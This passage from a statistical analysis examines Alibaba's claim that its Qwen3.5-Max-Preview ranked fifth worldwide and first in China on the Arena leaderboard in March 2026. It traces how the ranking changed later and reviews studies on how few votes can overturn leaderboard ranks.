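| 5 | Alibaba | 1464±9 |
| 6 | ByteDance | 1462±6 |
| 7 | Zhipu | 1455±6 |
| 8 | Moonshot | 1453±5 |
| 9 | Baidu | 1452±5 |

The five Chinese companies that GMT8 Press and Deep News counted in the top ten held fifth to ninth place, with 12 points between the first and the last. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Alibaba was larger than the gap between Alibaba and Baidu.

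Fifth was the highest place among companies that the votes could support for Alibaba, because the confidence intervals for the top models of all four American companies were entirely above its model's. The intervals for its four Chinese rivals all overlapped with its own, so Alibaba could have placed anywhere from fifth to ninth, and possibly lower if a company outside the top 30 had a model with a very wide interval.

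Alibaba still had good reason to cite the company ranking. In the list of models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.20 each took up two of the places ahead of Alibaba's model. Counting each of them once would move Alibaba's model from fourteenth to eleventh. For anyone who wants to know which firms can build competitive models, such as an investor or a business choosing a supplier, it matters little that Anthropic had five entries ahead of Alibaba and OpenAI had two. The company ranking shows that only four firms, all American, had better-scoring models.

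Fifth place does not show how far a company trails those above it. GPT-5.4 High's 21-point lead over Alibaba's model was modest in practice, since it means that GPT-5.4 High should win about 53 per cent of their battles.

### Was Alibaba first in China?

Alibaba had the highest score of any Chinese company, so the claim was correct as a description of the table. But the scores show that its model was better than its Chinese rivals only if its lead was larger than the uncertainty in that lead.

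Both scores in a comparison are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the margin on the lead is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

$$m_{\text{lead}} = \sqrt{m_A^2 + m_B^2}$$

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Max-Preview scored 1464±9, 2 points ahead of ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, which the Chinese press calls Doubao 2.0, at 1462±6. The margin of error on that lead was √(9² + 6²), or about 10.8 points, more than five times the lead itself.

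| Rival model | Developer | Score | Votes | Lead of Alibaba's preview | Lead larger than its margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview | ByteDance | 1462±6 | 11,000 | 2±10.8 | No |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 1455±6 | 11,000 | 9±10.8 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot | 1453±5 | 16,000 | 11±10.3 | Just |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | 1452±5 | 19,000 | 12±10.3 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 1452±6 | 10,000 | 12±10.8 | Yes |

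The preview was probably better than the models from Moonshot and Baidu, although rounding could change whether its lead over Moonshot's Kimi exceeds the margin of error. It may well have been better than GLM-5, but the votes are not enough to be sure. They give almost no evidence about whether it was better than ByteDance's model. Taken alone, the two scores imply about a 64 per cent chance that Alibaba's model was stronger. In a thousand battles without ties, a model with a 2-point lead should win 503.

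The 2-point lead is smaller than its margin of error even if the two models' errors are not independent. Arena computes all the scores together, so the errors might be partly correlated, which would make the margin on the lead smaller. But even if they were perfectly correlated, the margin would be 9 − 6 = 3 points.

More votes would narrow the margin of error only slowly. Each of these two models would need about 186,000 votes to bring the margin on their comparison down to 2 points, assuming new votes were as informative as the old ones. No model in the top 30 had that many.

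Alibaba Cloud also claimed first place in China without style control, and GMT8 Press reported first place among Chinese models in mathematics and on expert prompts. These placings give the overall claim some support, but less than three independent results would. The scores without style control come from the same 4,300 votes as the default ones, and the mathematics and expert scores come from subsets of those votes. A lucky run among them would tend to raise the model's position on all of these leaderboards.

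The comparison with Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-397B is more encouraging for the company. Customers already had that model, so a new flagship had to beat it to be worth launching. The preview led it by 12 points overall, slightly more than the margin of error. In AITNT News's copy of the creative-writing results, the preview led by 41 points (1465±23.6 against 1424±15.1), with a margin of error of 28. This is modest extra evidence that the preview was an improvement, since one category out of many can show a large gap by chance.

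Alibaba's first place also depended on an unreleased model. CodeSOTA lists no price for Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview or ERNIE 5.0. Among the Chinese models with a listed price, GLM-5 was first with 1455, followed by Kimi K2.5 Thinking with 1453 and Qwen3.5-397B with 1452. Those three were effectively tied, and anyone could download them. Their scores would have been more useful than the preview's to a business that wanted to use a Chinese model that week.

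The lead ended before more votes could confirm it. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), which uses Arena's data from 8 April, still lists the preview fifteenth, but with Zhipu's new GLM-5.1 one place ahead.

### What the press made of it

Deep News reported that the model had outperformed "leading overseas models such as GPT-4, Claude-4, and Grok-4". OpenAI had released GPT-4 three years earlier, so beating it was no achievement for a flagship model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had newer models that scored higher than Alibaba's. Other versions of the claim named GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 instead. This claim was more impressive but only partly true, because each name covers several entries on Arena, and Alibaba's preview ranked above some and below others.

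| Name in the claim | Versions that scored lower than 1464 | Versions that scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Default setting, 1463±8 | High, 1485±9 |
| Claude 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, with and without thinking, both 1453±3 | Opus 4.5, 1469±4; Opus 4.5 Thinking, 1474±4 |
| Claude 4 | Opus 4.1, 1447±3; Opus 4.1 Thinking, 1449±3 | None |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, 1461±4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking, 1472±4; Grok 4.20, 1481±9 and 1492±7 |

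The preview scored one point higher than GPT-5.4 at GPT-5.4's default setting, which is effectively a tie given the 12-point margin of error. At its High setting, GPT-5.4 scored 21 points higher than the preview, well beyond the margin of 12.7. A headline that Alibaba had overtaken GPT-5.4 therefore matched the scores only for the default setting.

The comparison with Claude 4.5 is more favourable to Alibaba. Its model led Sonnet 4.5 by 11 points, more than the margin of error of 9.5. It trailed Opus 4.5, the larger model of that generation, by 5 points, within the margin of 9.8, so the votes do not show that Opus 4.5 was better. They are only just enough to suggest that the thinking version of Opus 4.5 was better. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which led Alibaba's model by 37 points without thinking and 38 with it.

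Deep News kept the company ranking separate from the model's score, but other accounts confused the two. The title of Anna's post includes "Jumps to Fifth Place in Global Ranking", which suggests that the model itself came fifth. The text gives the model's correct rank of fifteenth and warns readers to treat the "fifth place" story carefully. GMT8 Press described Alibaba's place in the company ranking as China's entry into the global top five.

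Anna also listed benchmark results for "Qwen 3.5-Max", including 91.3 on AIME, a mathematics test, and 88.4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The post gives no source, and Alibaba had published no such results for the preview. It also dates the preview's launch to February, when Alibaba released other Qwen3.5 models, so the scores may belong to one of those. They therefore don't independently support the Arena result.

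GMT8 Press made the strongest claim, suggesting that Chinese models had entered the "global first echelon" in general ability, logical reasoning and multilingual understanding. The overall score is relevant to general ability, and the mathematics placing to logical reasoning. There was very little evidence about multilingual understanding, because the only published placing for a single language was for English.

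Whether the preview belonged to a first echelon depends on how broadly that group is defined. It was 38 points behind the leader, more than three times the margin of 10.8, so it was clearly not level with the best model on Arena. But it should win about 45 per cent of its decisive battles with that model. By that standard, models from four other Chinese companies were in much the same group, as was the model Alibaba had been giving away since February.

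## How the ranking changed after March 2026

Alibaba's first place among Chinese companies lasted about 19 days. Arena added Zhipu's GLM-5.1 to the text leaderboard on 7 April, and MUFG's list from the next day has it fourteenth, one place ahead of Qwen3.5-Max-Preview. Arena had added three other Chinese models since 19 March, from Xiaomi, Meituan and ByteDance, but all three scored below the preview in May. GLM-5.1 was the first Chinese model to pass the preview, unless ByteDance's older entry, which was 2 points behind in March, moved ahead for a day or two before then.

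At the same time, GLM-5.1 pushed Alibaba from fifth to sixth in the company ranking. Four American companies were already ahead of Alibaba. Two days later, Arena added Meta's much higher-scoring Muse Spark, which moved Alibaba down to seventh.

### A steady score and a falling rank

The preview's own score barely changed. It was 1464±9 from about 4,300 votes in March, and 1465±5 from 16,065 votes in Cherry AI's *模型榜单* (2026), an automated copy of Arena's table dated 17 May. The roughly 11,800 newer votes, taken alone, must therefore give about the same score.

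This removes one doubt about the debut, that a first score based on so few votes might have been lucky. By contrast, the thirteen models that had been ahead of the preview in March lost about 3 points on average, and GPT-5.3 Chat, which had tied with it at 1464, fell to 1449.

The preview's rank nevertheless fell from 14th to 24th. Nine of the ten additional entries ranked above it had joined the leaderboard since its debut: three versions of GPT-5.5, two of Claude Opus 4.7, another version of Grok 4.20, Muse Spark, GLM-5.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1. The tenth was GPT-5.4, whose score rose from 1463 to 1467. Twelve models now had intervals entirely above the preview's, compared with seven in March, and its rank spread ran from 13th to 35th.

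The extra votes also help to settle whether the preview really was better than the Chinese models it had to beat in March.

| Rival in March | Score in May | Preview's lead in March | Preview's lead in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 | 1456±4 | 2±10.8 | 9±6.4 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 | 1456±5 | 9±10.8 | 9±7.1 |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | 1450±4 | 12±10.3 | 15±6.4 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1449±4 | 11±10.3 | 16±6.4 |
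| Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B | 1445±4 | 12±10.8 | 20±6.4 |

By May every lead was larger than its margin of error. The comparison with ByteDance is less certain because its entry changed from Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview in March to Dola-Seed-2.0-Pro in May, though the two are probably the same model. The Pro entry had 28,792 votes, while GLM-5.1, which joined a day later, had 11,808, so Arena seems to have carried over the preview's votes. If so, Alibaba's claim to have had the best-scoring Chinese model in March was correct, although the votes available at the time were not enough to confirm it.

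GLM-5.1 and ERNIE 5.1 overtook the preview with 1472 points each, but neither was clearly better. Their 7-point leads were smaller than the margins of error, which were 7.8 and 8.6 points respectively. Alibaba had both won and lost first place by less than the margin of error. A more important difference for customers was that anyone could download GLM-5.1 or pay a published price to use it.

Ordering companies by their best models, the May table puts Alibaba eighth in the world and third in China, behind Baidu and Zhipu.

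### What became of the preview

Alibaba appears never to have released a finished Qwen3.5-Max. Arena's changelog shows no finished version on any leaderboard up to 26 October. The next Max model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, joined the text leaderboard on 30 April, six weeks after the debut. Cherry AI lists a price for that model, $1.04 per million input tokens and $6.24 per million output tokens, but none for Qwen3.5-Max-Preview.

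Arena has probably also taken the preview off the leaderboard. Arena's (2026) text leaderboard of 22 November has 427 models, and Arena lists 315 of them as having too little cost data to appear on its chart of score against price. Qwen3.5-Max-Preview is not among the 315, so Arena either has enough cost data for it or has removed it. Removal is more likely, because even Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which is newer and had a price, lacks enough data. Arena has removed Alibaba previews before. In June it took the preview of Qwen3.7-Plus off its image-understanding leaderboard on the day it added the finished model.

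### Alibaba's later Max models

Qwen3.6-Max-Preview did not improve Alibaba's position. In the May copy of the leaderboard it ranked 31st, with a score of 1458±9 from 4,088 votes, 7 points below the model it was meant to succeed. The margin of error on that difference is 10.3 points, so the newer model may have been just as good.

Arena added Qwen3.7-Max-Preview and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B on 14 May, according to its changelog. Neither model appears in Cherry AI's copy of 17 May, so the copy probably shows the table as it stood a few days earlier. Qwen3.7-Max-Preview had 1475 points in late July. That score would have put it about fourteenth in the May copy, with Alibaba sixth among companies and first in China again. Arena later added a version of Qwen3.7-Max dated 17 May, but only to its programming leaderboard.

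The highest-ranked Chinese model changed again in the summer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had entered the overall top ten in the week to 19 July. According to IT之家, Qwen3.8-Max joined the text leaderboard on 2 August in fifth place with 1496 points, 13 behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This was Alibaba's best result of the year. Kimi K3 was thirteenth with 1485.

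Anthropic owned all four models above Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba now ranked second among companies by the same rule that had placed it fifth in March. About a week later, in the next summary, IT之家 listed Qwen3.8-Max sixth with 1497 points, behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.2 with 1498. A 1-point difference is effectively a tie, but it moved Alibaba to third among companies.

| Leaderboard | Alibaba's best model | Score | Place among models | Alibaba among companies | Points behind the leader |
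|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Qwen3.5-Max-Preview | 1464±9 | 14th or 15th | 5th | 38 |
| Copy of 17 May | Qwen3.5-Max-Preview | 1465±5 | 24th | 8th | 37 |
| Week to 2 August | Qwen3.8-Max | 1496 | 5th | 2nd | 13 |
| Week to 9 August | Qwen3.8-Max | 1497 | 6th | 3rd | 10 |
| Week to 22 November | Qwen3.8-Max | 1484±4 | 26th | 5th at best | 43 |

Unlike the March preview, Qwen3.8-Max did not keep its first score, which had helped secure second place in the world. It fell from 1497 points in early August to 1484 in late November, by which time the model had 40,248 votes. The whole scale had not shifted, since over the same period Claude Fable 5 went from 1507 to 1504 and Kimi K3 from 1485 to 1488. The simplest explanation is that the early votes were somewhat lucky. Alibaba may also have altered the model, or later voters may have asked for things it did less well.

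Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, says it has 2.4 trillion parameters and that its weights are closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Cherry AI lists Qwen3.5-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview as proprietary, so the contrast does not apply to them.

Qwen4-Max was not in the top 30 of the text leaderboard on 22 November, so Alibaba's place there still depended on its August model. The eighteenth place that IT之家 reported in the headline of its summary for that week, next to a Google model's overall rank, was on Arena's separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

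### The votes Arena began counting in May

Many people use Arena to chat with one model that they have picked by name. Since March, Arena had been turning 10 per cent of these direct chats into battles as an experiment, with two randomly drawn models answering instead. On 12 May it began counting votes from these battles towards the leaderboards and said it would gradually add those collected since March. Qwen3.5-Max-Preview had been on the site for most of that time, so its vote count and score could change retroactively.

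Arena made the change partly because more votes make the margins of error smaller. The new battles begin partway through a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder than the old ones, with more programming and more detailed instructions. A model that gives good opening answers but loses track of long conversations would do worse under the new mix.

Arena found two biases in these votes. People tended to favour the answer on the left, and to favour models from the company whose model they had just been chatting with. If someone had been talking to a Claude model, another Claude model would have an advantage over a Qwen model in the battle that followed. If left uncorrected, the second bias would help the companies whose models people most often choose for direct chats.

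The correction works in the same way as style control, by adding terms to the regression. If *S* stands for the four style terms together, the predicted chance that the left model wins becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + S + \delta d + \omega o)}}$$

Here *d* is 1 if the battle began as a direct chat and 0 otherwise, so δ measures the advantage of being on the left in such battles. The other term, *o*, records whether one of the models comes from the same company as the earlier answers. Arena does not say how it codes *o*, but the natural coding is +1 if only the left model does, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. Arena estimates δ and ω together with the models' strengths, so these advantages no longer inflate a model's score.

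Like style control, the second correction may remove some genuine preference. People who choose Claude may like how it writes and would pick its answers in a blind test too. Arena treats this as a bias because it wants to estimate how a model would do with its users in general.

The new votes also contain no ties, because Arena discards a direct-chat battle if the user skips the vote. This could slightly widen the gaps between scores. In the earlier example of a 38-point lead with a third of battles tied, the stronger model won 58 per cent of the battles that had a winner. Counting only those battles would put the two models about 57 points apart. The actual effect must be much smaller, because most votes still come from ordinary battles.

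### What 1464 was worth in November

Arena's table of 22 November is based on 9.2 million votes. IT之家's copy for the week ending that day includes the margins of error. The last column below shows the share of battles that a model with 1464 points should win against each entry, counting ties as half a win.

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Expected share for a model with 1464 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
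| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527±10 | 41.0% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520±5 | 42.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513±9 | 43.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511±6 | 43.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506±6 | 44.0% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504±4 | 44.3% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503±9 | 44.4% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503±3 | 44.4% |
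| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1503±5 | 44.4% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501±4 | 44.7% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488±4 | 46.6% |
| 26 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 1484±4 | 47.1% |
| 29 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1482±8 | 47.4% |
| 30 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 1482±5 | 47.4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon was 63 points above the preview's debut score, which gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{63/400}} \approx 0.41$$

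In March 2026, the preview's expected win rate against the top-ranked model was about 45 per cent. Eight months later, its expected win rate against the leader at that time was only 4 percentage points lower, at about 41 per cent. The margins of error on the two models' scores combine to about 13.5 rating points, so the votes are consistent with a win rate between 39 and 43 per cent.

This is a prediction, and voters may never have compared the two models directly. Gemini 4 Carbon first appeared in the week to 15 November, according to IT之家, when Arena had probably already retired the preview. Their scores are linked only through other models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which has been on the leaderboard since February. Each link adds some error, and the comparison assumes that the linking models and voters' tastes stayed the same. New models, new users and the change in votes in May could all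 have shifted the scale.

The scale seems steady enough for this comparison, judging roughly by entries that stayed on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking had 1501 points in March, 1498 in the May copy and 1496 in November. The thinking version, which Arena now seems to list as "High", had 1502, 1502 and 1503. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro went from 1463 in May to 1466 in November. Shifts of this size would change the 41 per cent figure by less than one percentage point.

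Ranks are much less stable over time than scores. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking led the table in March and was still eighth in November, but the preview would have fallen from fourteenth to somewhere in the sixties. Arena's November page has Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 1468 in May, in 60th place, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which scored 1458, in 68th. More than fifty models fell within the 39 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and the preview's score, so each point in that range is worth more than one place on average.

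A model can also lose places within days without getting any worse. On 18 November, Arena (2026) ranked Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 64th out of 422 models. Four days later, it ranked 68th out of 427.

On 22 November, Moonshot ranked first among Chinese companies. Its Kimi K3 was 4 points ahead of second-placed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, a gap smaller than the 5.7-point margin of error. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was 2 points behind Alibaba. Arena's own page gives Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 1481 points, so four Chinese companies were within 7 points of each other. ByteDance and Baidu, which had ranked sixth and ninth in the world in March, had no model in the top 30.

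Google, Meta, Anthropic and Moonshot all had models that scored higher than Alibaba's best. Alibaba was therefore no higher than fifth worldwide, the place it had publicised in March, and lower if OpenAI or xAI was also ahead. Neither company had a model in the top fifteen. The best Chinese model was 39 points behind the leader, almost exactly as far as Qwen3.5-Max-Preview had been at its debut, although Qwen3.8-Max had briefly cut the gap to 10 in early August.

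## What statistical reanalyses show about small leads

Outside researchers have used sets of past votes published by Arena to test how firmly votes support ranks. These votes predate Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, but Arena computed the preview's score in much the same way, so the tests help show how seriously to take its 2-point lead over ByteDance, or its fourteenth or fifteenth place.

### How few votes can change first place

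In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to delete from Arena's data to change the leader. Their main data set has 57,477 votes on 64 models, from when two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo ranked first and second. Deleting two votes was enough to swap them.

There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from 57,477, so trying every pair was not practical. Huang and colleagues instead fitted the Bradley-Terry model once and estimated how far each vote pulled the scores. Deleting one vote changes the models' coefficients by approximately

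$$\Delta\beta \approx -(y - p)\,H^{-1}x$$

Here *x* is the battle's row of +1, −1 and zeros, *y* is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost, and *p* is the fitted chance that it would win. The matrix *H* records how much information the battles contain about each model. The more battles a model has, the less any one of them affects its score. The difference *y* − *p* measures how surprising the result was. If the left model has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the difference is 0.1 when it wins and −0.9 when it loses, so deleting the upset moves the scores nine times as far as deleting the expected result.

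To test a given rank, the researchers compared models just above it with models just below it, starting with the closest pair. They sorted the votes by their approximate effect on the gap, deleted the most influential ones and refitted the ranking model to the rest. The refit is exact, so the rank changes they report are real. The search can miss smaller sets of votes that have a large effect together but little effect individually, so the counts are upper limits on the number of votes needed to change the ranking.

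In both deleted votes, the user preferred a lower-ranked model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. One user asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and chose an unfinished answer from Vicuna-13B. The other asked for challenging C++ projects for a student's CV, and chose a small model's list of general AI applications. GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, favoured GPT-4 Turbo's answer both times.

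The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 Turbo led before the deletion. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* repeats the wrong order, in which GPT-4-0125-preview lost first place. The deleted votes were losses for that model, so deleting them raised its score and must have moved it from second to first.

Changing third place took 29 deletions, while changing fifth took three and changing tenth or twentieth took one. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, in fifth place, fell behind Mistral Medium once the researchers deleted three of its wins over the leader.

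Ranks based on confidence intervals, which Arena used until November 2025, were somewhat more stable, but deleting 29 votes (0.05 per cent of the total) still changed which models shared first place.

The most robust ranking came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 purpose-written questions with answers judged by 58 people, mostly graduate students. Replacing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude v1 at the top required deleting 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful questions made the ranking more robust. These may have helped, but MT-Bench also had only six models, which made a close contest for first place less likely.

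### Worst cases and ordinary chance

Two votes in 57,477 is 0.003 per cent, which makes the ranking look more fragile than it is. Every influential vote that Huang and colleagues examined involved at least one of the models that changed places, so most of the 57,477 votes had little effect on the result. The percentage also shrinks as a data set grows, even for sound leads. For a model with *n* battles against equal opponents, reversing about 0.98√*n* votes would erase a lead that just passes the usual 95 per cent test, ignoring the uncertainty in the rival's score. This is 64 votes out of 4,300, or 1.5 per cent, but 310 out of 100,000, or 0.3 per cent.

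The main defence of Arena's ranks is that real votes aren't selected for deletion by how much their loss would change the ranking. If a council candidate wins by two votes, deleting two of the winner's ballots produces a tie even if the count was accurate. A confidence interval covers only random variation in the votes, not the effect of deleting selected ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested random deletion, removing 1 per cent of the Arena votes (about 575) in each of 100 trials. The leader stayed first in 77 per cent of the trials, and in 97 per cent when they removed only 0.1 per cent of the votes. In each of the eight other data sets they examined, the leader stayed first in every trial with 1 per cent removed.

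One of those data sets contains 109,892 NBA games, and deleting 17 results changed the top team. Basketball results don't depend on anyone's taste, so this kind of fragility doesn't show that Arena's voters were careless. It mainly shows that the best competitors were close together. Wider gaps were harder to overturn. When the researchers removed the second-placed model from the Arena data, it took 38 deletions to change the leader, and when they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63.

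The deletion test has one advantage over confidence intervals in that it doesn't assume votes are independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Arena's public data do not identify voters. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check whether one person's votes depend on each other, but they can read the few votes on which a model's rank depends and judge whether those votes look odd.

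The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the deletion study's senior author, as saying that if a first place depends on two or three votes, one can't assume the model will consistently outperform the others in use. This is correct, but it applies to any very small lead.

### Adding, reversing and removing

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding votes, reversing votes and removing whole models. On the same 57,477 votes, they could change the leader with five deletions, nine additions or three reversals. Reversals are the most powerful because each one deletes a vote and adds its opposite. Two deletions are known to be enough, so the search can miss the smallest number and its counts are only upper limits.

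They also set a stricter test, in which the lower model had to finish so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Between 22nd and 23rd place, this raised the deletions needed from 2 to 19 and the reversals needed from 1 to 12. On average across their data sets, the stricter test required 13 times as many changes. In each data set, they tested the boundary where the two models were already closest to meeting it, so most other boundaries should be harder to overturn.

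The overall ranking was much more stable than the positions of individual models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. After they reversed 30 votes chosen to disrupt the ranking the most, tau was still about 0.985. Sixty-four models form 2,016 pairs, so only about 15 pairs had changed order. Changing 30 votes at random had almost no effect.

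The top three were the hardest group to change. When the researchers could only add votes, and the stronger model had to win each added battle, they needed roughly 120 votes to change it. Changing the top ten, twenty or forty took only a few. This matters for Alibaba because most of the placings it publicised were between fifth and tenth.

Removing a whole model had wider effects. Deleting the battles of the most influential model, 6.2 per cent of the total, moved 28 other models, one of them by ten places, and changed five places in the top ten. Arena often retires models, but this result applies only if it also discards their old votes. Models with many battles tended to have the most influence, so removing Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, which had about 4,300 votes in March, would probably have changed little.

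The exact counts from these two studies don't apply to March 2026. Both studies use the same data, in which the average model had about 1,800 battles, and the scores included neither style control nor the weighting Arena introduced in July 2025. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also warn that their approximations may become less accurate when many votes change at once, and that their measure of uncertainty doesn't account for biased judges or links between prompts. The general pattern should still hold, with a firm overall order but uncertain order among neighbouring models, because it follows from how close the scores are.

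### Models that resemble one another

Both studies change the votes but keep the Bradley-Terry model, which could also be wrong. It gives each competitor one number and assumes that the odds between any two depend only on their numbers, regardless of which other competitors are present or how alike the two are.

Fang and colleagues describe a general form of this assumption, Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. They note that critics often cite the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the operator adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the axiom, the odds between car and red bus must stay even, so each of the three options gets a third of the commuters. In reality, half would still drive, and the two buses would share the rest.

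Arena always shows two answers per battle, so a new Qwen model cannot split the vote with an older one within a battle, the way two similar candidates might in an election.

Similarity can still distort the odds between two models. If two guidebooks to Rome were identical except that one had a better map, almost everyone would choose that one. Yet each might win about half the time against a completely different guidebook, because that choice is a matter of taste. No single score for each book can describe all three comparisons.

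Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models by how closely the two were related. They then added a multiplier, *k*, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

For unrelated models, *k* is set to 1, which gives the ordinary formula. A *k* of 1.37 means the votes are as one-sided as the ordinary formula would predict if the gap were 37 per cent larger.

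| Relation between the models | *k* without ties | 95% interval | *k* with ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 |

For example, the results of Meta's Llama 3 models against other models imply that the 70-billion-parameter version should beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 60.3 per cent of decisive battles. It won 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 decisive battles between them.

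The last column matters most for Arena's scores, because Arena counts ties as half wins. The effect is only about half as large in that column, partly because related models tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44 per cent of battles between versions of one model, compared with 35 per cent between unrelated models.

Bakshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 135,634 votes from 2025, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, though that data set is too small to give precise figures for each relation. The effect remained when they gave each model a new score every week, so changes in models or voters over time do not explain it. They could not establish the cause. Voters may be comparing the few details in which similar answers differ, or voters may vary in how much they like the traits that related models share.

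Correcting for the effect hardly changed the ranking. In the older data, scores moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no model moved more than three places. About 89 per cent of votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models had little influence on the order. In the 2025 data, a correction based on how similarly models wrote moved some scores by up to 21 points, mostly for models whose answers were unlike other models' answers.

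These results support Arena's broad order but not its smallest leads. The average correction of 2.2 points is slightly larger than Alibaba's lead over ByteDance in March, so a reasonable change to the formula could have changed which company ranked first in China with the same votes.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula that allows preferences to run in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the models have no single consistent order. It predicted new votes hardly any better than the Bradley-Terry model, so cycles do not seem to be a serious problem on Arena.

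Alibaba has many related models on the leaderboard. Its Qwen1.5 family supplied nine of the study's 49 pairs of different-sized models, more than any other family. When related models of different sizes face each other, the stronger one wins more often than their scores predict. This may raise a flagship's score and lower those of its smaller relatives, but the effect should be small as long as most of their opponents come from other companies.

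The similarity effect matters more when comparing a new Qwen model with an old one. Qwen3.5-Max-Preview led Qwen3.5-397B by 12 points in March, so by the ordinary formula it should win 51.7 per cent of their decisive battles. If the two are different sizes of one generation, a multiplier of 1.26 raises this to 52.2 per cent. Telling that apart from an even contest would take about 2,000 decisive battles between them. Direct battles are more practical for larger gaps. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 decisive votes between two related models were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

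They also tested the red-bus prediction by asking four language models to choose between two or three answers. Eight models wrote the answers, including two sizes of Qwen3. When they pooled the choices over all prompts, adding a near-copy of one model took votes mainly from that model and not from the unrelated one. Within individual prompts, the effect was clear for only two of the four judges. The effect would matter for Arena only if the site began showing three or more answers at once.

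The main evidence is fairly thin because it covers only 17 pairs of versions, and Arena did not pair models at random. When Bakshi and colleagues set a correction using older votes and applied it to newer models, they could not show that it improved the predicted odds between related models. Arena therefore has no strong reason yet to adopt such a correction for its main ranking.

### How firm the March placings were

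A rough calculation applies the idea of influential votes to Qwen3.5-Max-Preview. Assume that all its *n* battles were against equal opponents and had no ties, and that no other score changed. For a gap of *d* points, let

$$q = 10^{-d/400}$$

Closing the gap then takes this many deletions or reversals:

$$\text{deletions} = \frac{n}{2}(1 - q), \qquad \text{reversals} = \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{1 - q}{1 + q}$$

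With 4,300 votes, the results for five rivals are as follows.

| Rival in March | Gap to the preview | Deletions | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview | 2 points behind | 25 | 12 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 | 9 points behind | 109 | 56 |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | 12 points behind | 144 | 74 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High | 21 points ahead | 245 | 130 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 38 points ahead | 422 | 234 |

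Fewer deletions would be enough if they were all upsets, but never fewer than the number of reversals.

Chance alone can produce a small lead. In 4,300 even battles, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about 33, so it falls within 64 of the expected number 95 per cent of the time. The lead over ByteDance depended on 12 votes, well within that range. The lead over Zhipu was also within it, and the lead over Baidu was just outside. The preview's deficits against OpenAI and Anthropic were far too large for chance to explain.

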